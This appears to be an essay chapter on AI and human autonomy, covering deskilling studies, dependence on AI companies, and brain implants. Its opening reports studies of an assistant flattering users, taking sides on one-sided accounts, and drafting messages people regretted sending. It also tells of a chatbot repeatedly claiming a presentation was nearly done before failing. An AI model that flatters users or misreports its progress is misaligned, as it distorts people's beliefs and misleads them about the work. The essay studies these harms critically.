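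In some conversations, the assistant wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. The user sent them and came back for more. In others, it called a partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side of the story, and users seldom objected.

Anthropic emphasises in its summary that users voluntarily gave up their judgement by asking "what should I do?", that Claude obliged, and that users were not passively manipulated. This describes many cases fairly, but it is also convenient for the company. The most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs was the assistant's flattering agreement. By Dworkin's standard, a user's willingness is also weaker evidence of autonomy if flattery helped to produce it.

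Among the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to instill a false belief, the raters found signs in about 720 that the user had adopted one. Some users had taken up conspiracy theories and then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. In about 270 conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message the assistant had drafted. Several regretted it immediately, and the phrase "it wasn't me" appeared in one cluster of conversations.

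Most conversations with potential for harm contained no signs of actual harm. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they think the true rates of harm are probably higher. Someone who regretted a message might never have told the assistant, and someone who still held a false belief would have seen nothing to regret. The model used to analyze the conversations could also have found harm where there was none in individual cases, because it inferred what users believed and did from text alone.

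### Why approval doesn't reveal the problem

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models but continued over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it.

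The potential for disempowerment rose even within the riskiest topics, so the increase probably can't be explained only by more users bringing personal problems to Claude. People may have become more comfortable confiding in it. Or the models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so complaints about such mistakes made up less of the feedback. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

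Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, on all three parts of the definition. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users in this second group apparently couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering model.

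A company that trains its assistant on approval could therefore make the problem worse. To test this, the researchers used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. For each prompt, a scoring model of the kind used in training chose from up to 32 replies. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Giving it more replies to choose from did not substantially change how often it chose a disempowering one, so training the assistant with it would neither have made the problem much worse nor fixed it.

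### What daily users think they gain

Transcripts don't show what people do after closing the chat, or why they come back. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined both through video diaries and two-hour interviews in homes and offices. The study covered 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers, though most participants mainly used ChatGPT.

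Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable, and this mattered more to them than its mistakes. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and had taken her from 60 to over 80 per cent of her potential.

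Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and got a made-up figure, but this didn't make him more cautious. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said. Placani's distinction between believing something and acting as if one believes it fits him well. He didn't believe the chatbot was a good authority, but he thought it was worth continuing to use.

Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives perceived the largest gains. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt cut off from friends and family, described her chatbot as her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister". She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People with little confidence in their own judgement deferred more. Lila kept revising work emails with ChatGPT, berated herself for the wasted time, and said she had come to assume that its writing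 was better than hers.

Rhonda and Angela may well have gained autonomy, if they had wanted to leave for years and AI helped them do it. Lila seems to have lost some, since she deferred out of a self-doubt that she herself rejected. But the researchers couldn't check how much of any change AI caused. They also recruited only daily users, so the study left out people who had tried chatbots and given up.

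The argument that people needn't decide for themselves if they are happier deferring to AI requires, at least, evidence that deferring makes them better off. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes this argument, according to which preferring autonomy to better results is a bias. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found any discernible long-term benefit to well-being. One of them found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

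## Dependence: lost skills and the company that can withdraw the service

Rhonda, the business owner whose chatbot failed ten hours before her meeting with investors, could still make the presentation herself. If she had forgotten how or never learned, she would have had nothing to show them and might have paid almost any price to get the chatbot working again.

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) made this a general principle in *Power-Dependence Relations*: A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if she cares more about what A helps her get, and less if she can easily get it elsewhere. A builder, for instance, depends more on a bank the more he wants to build a house and the harder it is to get a loan from other lenders. Like domination in Pettit's sense, a company can have this power even if it never uses it.

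Companies depend on their customers too. But losing one subscriber would barely affect OpenAI, while that subscriber might lose help with most of her work. Emerson calls the difference between two parties' power over each other a power advantage.

He left the exact formula for dependence to be determined by observation, but a simple version shows how skills and alternatives interact. Suppose a woman's work is worth 100 to her when she uses her assistant. It would be worth 70 with no assistant and 95 with a rival company's, minus 10 for the trouble of switching. If the company that provides her assistant withdrew it, she would switch to the rival's, end up with 85, and so lose 15.

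Suppose a worker's output is worth 100 with her AI assistant, 85 with a rival assistant and 70 unaided. If she gets out of practice and her unaided work falls to 50, she would still lose only 15 by switching to the rival, so the company that supplies her assistant has no more power over her than before. But she would lose 50 instead of 30 if every assistant became unavailable, or if hers did and it had no rivals. Lost skill therefore gives a company more power mainly when the user has no alternative. Otherwise, it makes her more dependent on the industry as a whole.

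### Skill after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask an assistant running GPT-5 for help. The assistant had every solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

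The other experiments followed the same plan, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
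| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 participants without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants may have remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone without help beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

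Carnegie Mellon University, where Liu works, reprinted a magazine article about the research, Cramer's *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (2026). It reports that people solved about 20 per cent fewer problems after losing the assistant and skipped twice as many. Those figures fit the first experiment, but in the second, which was larger and fairer, people solved about 8 per cent fewer. Although the article's title refers to brain performance, the researchers measured only people's answers.

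It is unclear whether anyone lost a skill. People without the assistant had just practised on similar problems, while many of those with it had copied the answers. Missing ten minutes of practice doesn't make someone very dependent, since she can quickly make it up. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which would make unaided work feel harder and further help more tempting. If so, the effect could build up over months of use, but nobody has shown this yet.

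How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had an assistant. But people chose how to use it, so the hint-seekers may have been keener to learn. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

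### Students who practised with AI

An experiment in a Turkish high school avoided this problem by assigning students to different kinds of help. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others with a version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes.

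KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it. Pupils with a tutoring version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

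AI help can also improve what people can do unaided. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with no hints, but the two groups that received hints did not differ significantly from each other.

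Remembering what one has learned takes further work. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted exercises. Students who then had to recall the material at intervals did better on the final test than students who studied with AI however they liked.

These experiments are small compared with the number of students who now do their homework with a chatbot at hand. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by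 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3 per cent in high schools and 9 per cent in middle schools, and didn't change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

In supervised placement tests, where students couldn't easily use AI, they took no less time on word problems but got more of them wrong. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 per cent, so a student who used to get 70 per cent right would now get about 64 per cent. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

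Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see which students used AI, and four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation other than AI use for students getting better at word problems only when unsupervised. An employer who relied on the unsupervised scores would overestimate what these students can do alone, and the students might too.

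The best-known study of AI and writing is much weaker evidence. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. People who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Some of the ChatGPT users wrote without it in a final session, and the differences didn't entirely disappear, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

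Only 18 people took part in the final session of the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* study. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the design needed about 159 participants. It also objects that the preprint reports some results inconsistently and doesn't explain its statistical corrections clearly, and it notes that weaker brain connectivity can reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy. People who had used a search engine quoted their essays as well as those who had used nothing, which counts against the idea that any outside help creates "cognitive debt". People also find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write, even if their ability to write hasn't changed.

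### Doctors who lost their AI assistant

Experienced doctors could lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that they looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, compared with 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards.

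Missing that many adenomas would seriously harm patients, but the comparison can't show that AI caused the decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Other measures, such as adenomas found per procedure, didn't fall significantly, though they would be expected to if the doctors had become less skilled. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

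A Norwegian trial then found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
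|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was about the same as before. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The inexperienced doctors took part for up to about two years, and the improvement normally expected over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

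An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls the result reassuring. On current evidence, AI may have weakened some doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't seem to do so everywhere.

### Whether losing a skill costs power

People have always let some skills go. Ships' officers once found their position with a sextant and the stars, and most now use satellite navigation. They hardly lost power when they stopped practising with the sextant, since they can find their way more accurately and have more time for other work. The same might be true of someone who forgets how to write a formal letter because an assistant does it well.

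This reply is convincing when the substitute is reliable, the person can replace it if it fails, and she doesn't need the old skill to judge it. Satellite navigation largely meets these conditions in peacetime. Most receivers can use European, Russian or Chinese satellites as well as the American GPS. An officer can also check her position against radar, a lighthouse or the depth of the water without knowing any astronomy.

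In wartime, jamming can block all the satellite navigation systems at once. Partly out of concern about attacks on GPS, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, years after dropping it. Having several substitutes offers little protection if they would all fail together, as two AI assistants might if both run in the same data centres.

Only some people need to keep the skill. A fleet needs a few officers who can use a sextant, and a firm may need only a few people who can write a contract unaided. Relearning time also matters, since someone who could recover a skill in a week is less dependent than someone who would need five years of medical training.

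AI assistants most often fail the condition that users can judge the substitute. A doctor has to decide whether a spot the AI marks is really a polyp and notice any polyps it misses. If she loses the ability to find polyps herself, she also becomes worse at supervising the AI. A pupil who never learned to set up a word problem can't tell whether a chatbot has set it up correctly.

Programming is similar. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, describes a trial that Anthropic ran with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They did exercises with a Python library, and some used an AI assistant while the others coded by hand. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about the material immediately afterwards. Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, acknowledged that junior engineers who learn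 this way may lack the skills to check code that AI writes. Because the engineers were learning something new, the trial shows how people can fail to acquire a skill but doesn't show how experts lose skills they already have.

A longer study could test whether people who check work with AI become worse at checking it without AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order, then taking it away for occasional tests. Because some teams would get the tool later than others, researchers could separate its effect from other changes over time, which the Polish comparison couldn't do. They could also give some teams extra practice to see whether it prevents a decline.

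### When the company changes or withdraws the service

A company can take away something a user has no substitute for, even if her own skills are intact. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released a new model, GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that these customers had asked for more time to move uses such as creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

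On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so 15 days later. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. OpenAI said that improvements in its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, made the change workable. It retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

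Users protested online under the slogan "Keep4o". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of their posts. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as having built their work around the model, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. Others complained that nobody had given them a choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A larger analysis of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that users most often discussed whether they could trust the company and how it had responded. They also discussed how much notice they got and whether the replacement was ready. Both papers cover only people who cared enough to post, and other users may have welcomed the newer models.

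Emerson's principle helps explain why the protests worked once and then failed. He wrote that the weaker party can reduce a power advantage by joining with others, so that the stronger party can't turn to someone else. In August, many subscribers complained at once and could have cancelled. By February, few people used the model every day, so OpenAI risked less by removing it. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Large organisations also get better terms than individuals. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, they can keep certain older models for a limited period, though GPT-4o is no longer among them.

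OpenAI can't be expected to run every old model for ever, and some people may be better off without one known for flattery. But whether withdrawing the model was good for users is a separate question from who had the power to withdraw it.

In an earlier case, a company changed its service but kept it available. The app Replika gives users an AI companion, which some regard as a romantic partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Many users complained that their companion had become cold or was no longer the same person, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February.

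These users depended on Luka because they were attached to a particular companion, not because they had lost a skill. Other apps offered companions, but even an equally good one would not have replaced the one they missed. Attachment can therefore give a company power even in a competitive market.

People with implants may be unable to switch at all. Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by a disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a small external computer, which sent signals to electrodes in the eye. Wearers saw patterns of light that helped some make out doorways or people. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that more than 350 people had received the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020, leaving users without repairs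 or upgrades.

Ross Doerr, one of the users, needed a brain scan, and his doctors wanted to know whether an MRI would be safe with the implant. He couldn't get an answer from the company. Another user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in New York when her implant stopped working for good. She left it in her eye because removing it would have meant more surgery.

In this case the company had run short of money and could no longer provide what its customers needed. It didn't use its power to get anything from them. Dependence can harm people even when the company has no wish to exploit it, so a promise of good conduct isn't enough to protect them.

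### Remedies and whom they bind

A right to data portability makes it easier to switch providers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company, in a machine-readable form, and pass it on to another company. The right covers data that the company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, and it binds companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. A ChatGPT user could take her conversations to a competitor, but not the GPT-4o model, because the right covers only her data.

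A user can avoid that problem by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Nobody else can withdraw a copy on her own computer, or alter it the way Otto's publisher could alter his notebook. But she has to maintain it herself, and it may be less capable than the models companies rent out. If she runs it on a hired server, she depends on a new provider, though one that is easier to replace.

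Lawmakers can also impose duties on companies that change or end a service. A 2019 EU directive on digital content applies to businesses that supply digital services to consumers for money or, in most cases, for personal data. If a business wants to change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for consumers, the business must tell them in advance, and they can cancel free of charge within 30 days unless it lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The directive might have helped Replika's European subscribers get their money back, but it wouldn't have restored their companions, because it doesn't give customers a right to continued service.

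Freedom to leave a service is worth little to someone who has an implant. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, researchers and sponsors should arrange before a trial how participants will keep getting a treatment that still benefits them. The declaration is a professional standard, not a law, and it doesn't cover people who receive a device after it has gone on sale, as most Argus II users did. A duty to support these people would also have to remain in force if the company went bankrupt. Regulators could, for example, require companies to set money aside for repairs or to deposit designs and software with someone who could take over.

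Other rules concern neural data, the information that devices record from the brain. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his brain data on its servers. He couldn't get full access to his recordings without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Under Chile's civil code, the ruling is binding only in that case, though it may influence other companies.

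In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which does not bind companies. Governments must submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done, but they don't have to turn it into law. Colorado and California changed their privacy laws in 2024 to add neural data to the sensitive information that covered businesses must protect.

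These rules limit what a company can learn about people and how it can use that knowledge, but they give users no right to repairs or continued service. Girardi had his data deleted, but deletion would not have helped Ross Doerr, who needed the company to keep its records and answer his doctors' question.

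## Brain implants, worn devices and the argument for merging with AI

Some of the people who build AI think that humans can keep up with it only by joining it. Elon Musk has described this as the purpose of Neuralink, his brain implant company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a related case in *The Merge*, an essay from 2017. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. AI will outperform unaided people at almost every intellectual task.
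2. What holds people back is mainly the slow link between their brains and their computers.
3. Engineers can build a fast link.
4. People with a fast link would keep their standing beside AI, or their control over it.

If all four are true, people have a strong reason to connect their brains to AI.

Musk himself has made two of the claims behind the argument for merging with AI. Daily Maverick quotes him as saying that people beat computers in fewer intellectual pursuits every year, and that machines will soon far surpass people. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his complaint that "we have a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is too slow.

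Altman's essay argues for a merge without mentioning a slow link. He expects people to build superhuman AI, and thinks two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He thinks it could involve electrodes, or could mean that everyone becomes close friends with a chatbot. He wants people and AI to form one team whose members care about each other, which could happen without people being in charge. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with the essay.

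The first premise is a forecast. People who accept it can still reject the argument, because any of the other three premises might be false.

### How an implant turns brain activity into commands

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from the cells closest to it. In the motor cortex, which controls movement, some cells spike more often when a person tries to move a hand to the left, and others when she tries to move it to the right. These cells often keep responding this way after paralysis, when the signals no longer reach her muscles.

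Before she can control a cursor, the software has to learn her patterns of spikes. Targets appear on a screen, and she tries to move towards them while a computer records the spikes and works out which patterns go with which direction. It then estimates the direction from the spikes and moves the cursor, many times a second. She watches the cursor and corrects its course, as she would with a mouse. The software can treat another attempted movement, such as squeezing the hand, as a click.

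Decoding speech takes more steps. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed 45-year-old man with severely impaired speech. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the system displays them. A synthetic voice, trained to sound like he did before the illness, can read them aloud.

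The implant therefore decodes his attempts to move his mouth, not his thoughts in general. The language model also influences what he appears to say, because it fills in likely words where the sounds are unclear. One sentence that he rated only "mostly correct" came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The sentence is fluent, so a listener couldn't tell which part was wrong. He can correct the text by looking at buttons on the screen or by moving the cursor.

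### What bits per second measures

Researchers compare such devices by how much information they transmit. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of eight targets conveys three bits. People also make mistakes, and *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) gives the standard formula that allows for them:

*bits per second* = (1/*T*) × [log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂ ((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))]

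Here *N* is the number of targets, *P* is the share of correct selections, and *T* is the time per selection in seconds. Someone who selects one of ten targets every second without a mistake transmits 3.3 bits per second. If one in ten of her selections is wrong, the rate falls to 2.5.

This formula treats all targets as equally likely, but a reader of English text can often guess the next letter, so Zheng and Meister count only about one bit per character. A fast typist who produces 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, types ten characters a second and so transmits about ten bits per second.

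### What trials had shown by late 2026

The man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. The software got 53 per cent of the sentences completely right. He corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct.

The study appeared in Nature Medicine. Its often-quoted accuracy of more than 99 per cent comes from tests in which he repeated sentences shown on a screen. In those tests he tried to speak aloud and managed about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. His carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect him to the equipment by wires that pass through his skin. The results are impressive, but they come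 from one person, so they don't show how well the implant would work for others.

Neuralink has tested its wireless implant on more people. A robot inserts the implant's flexible electrodes. In November 2026 the company said it had worked with more than 30 participants and had US Food and Drug Administration permission to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence regulators use to decide whether a company may sell a device. China approved an implanted brain-computer interface in March 2026, but no health authority had approved a Neuralink device by the end of October.

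Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports the company's own performance claims. Neuralink says people without a disability transmit 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and several participants have reached this range. It says one of them, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters. Neuralink has also started a trial that aims to restore speech.

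The table converts the word rates using Zheng and Meister's method. The phone typing and conversation speeds come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of trials.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 160 | 13 | Research literature |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 | Research literature |
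| Speech implant at home | 56 | 4.7 | Peer-reviewed, one person |
| Neuralink, imagined fingers | up to 40 | 3.3 | Company claim |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 | Research literature |
| Mouse | – | 8 to 10 | Company claim |
| Neuralink cursor, Nick | – | more than 10 | Company claim |
| Cursor of the man with ALS | – | 2.9 | Peer-reviewed, one person |

The cursor rates are not directly comparable with the rates for words, because cursor tests count every target as equally likely. We also can't conclude that Neuralink's cursor is three times as good as the one used by the man with ALS. Neuralink selected its best performers, and his electrodes were in the speech area rather than the hand area, although Card and colleagues say his result is comparable to some from the hand area.

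Paradromics, another American company, reports a much higher rate of more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, which it says is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink or the academic trials have demonstrated. But this figure comes from a benchmark run before human trials. It measured how much information the device could collect, whereas the human trials measured how fast people could do something they intended. The company also reports four years of stable recordings in *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, which it updated in October 2026. That stability would matter to patients because implants are hard to replace.

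Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is at an earlier stage. It raised about $250 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the company wants to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, an approach it describes as non-invasive. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI said that brain-computer interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. If the plan succeeds, OpenAI would have a stake in both the brain interface and the AI assistant it connects to.

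So engineers can build a link fast enough to transform the life of someone who can't speak or move, but they haven't yet built one that lets a healthy person communicate much faster than she can with her mouth and hands, as the third premise requires.

### Whether the link is what holds people back

Zheng and Meister doubt that a faster link would help healthy people, because they estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. Their most useful example is blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, in which a competitor inspects the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The time spent looking can therefore be measured separately from the time spent moving. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so taking in one of them means absorbing about 65 bits. One world-record solver did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A champion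 who memorised the order of a pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and someone memorising strings of ones and zeros took in 5.

The eyes, by contrast, collect more than a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even with an implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around this limit.

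Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, gives about 39 bits per second for speech if one counts the sounds and about 13 if one counts the words, which are what matter for telling an AI what to do.

Other researchers question whether there is one fixed limit. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a moving target. They separated the predictable part of the movement, which the brain can handle with almost no effort, from the unpredictable part, which people have to correct for. People processed more information per second when the task was harder. This is evidence against a constant rate, but not evidence that a person could process a hundred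 times as much.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings about conscious tasks "airtight", but said that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He is probably right, since people constantly adjust dozens of muscles as they walk. An implant that controlled an artificial leg might need to carry some of that information, but a person asking an AI to write a report doesn't need to send it any.

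Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a more serious doubt. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that stays inside the brain. Jiang leaves this possibility open but gives a reason to doubt it. A skilled cube solver makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn. The rest depends on practised movements, touch and the mechanics of the cube. If most complex behaviour works like this, there may be no backlog of decisions for a faster connection to transmit.

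Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts that people decide slowly but still wants fast links. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a fairground game in which a player sees a picture and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss most of the fun. Angle concludes that people with disabilities shouldn't have to settle for a system that does everything for them after a few words. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, and measuring bits per second doesn't capture it. But it doesn't support Musk's argument, because enjoying the game more wouldn't help anyone keep up with AI.

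How much time a faster link would save also depends on how much of a person's work is spent sending instructions. Suppose a woman works with an AI in ten-minute cycles. She thinks about what she wants for three minutes, types for half a minute, waits for one minute, and reads and checks the result for the remaining five and a half. An infinitely fast output link would save her the half-minute of typing, which is 5 per cent of the cycle.

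She could get most of this saving without surgery. If she types 36 words a minute, as people do on phones, her 30-second instruction is 18 words long. She could say it in about seven seconds, saving 23 of the 30. An infinitely fast link would save 80 per cent of the time of a paralysed man who needs eight of the ten minutes to spell out an instruction, so the second premise is true of him, but not of most people.

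### Who would be in control after a merge

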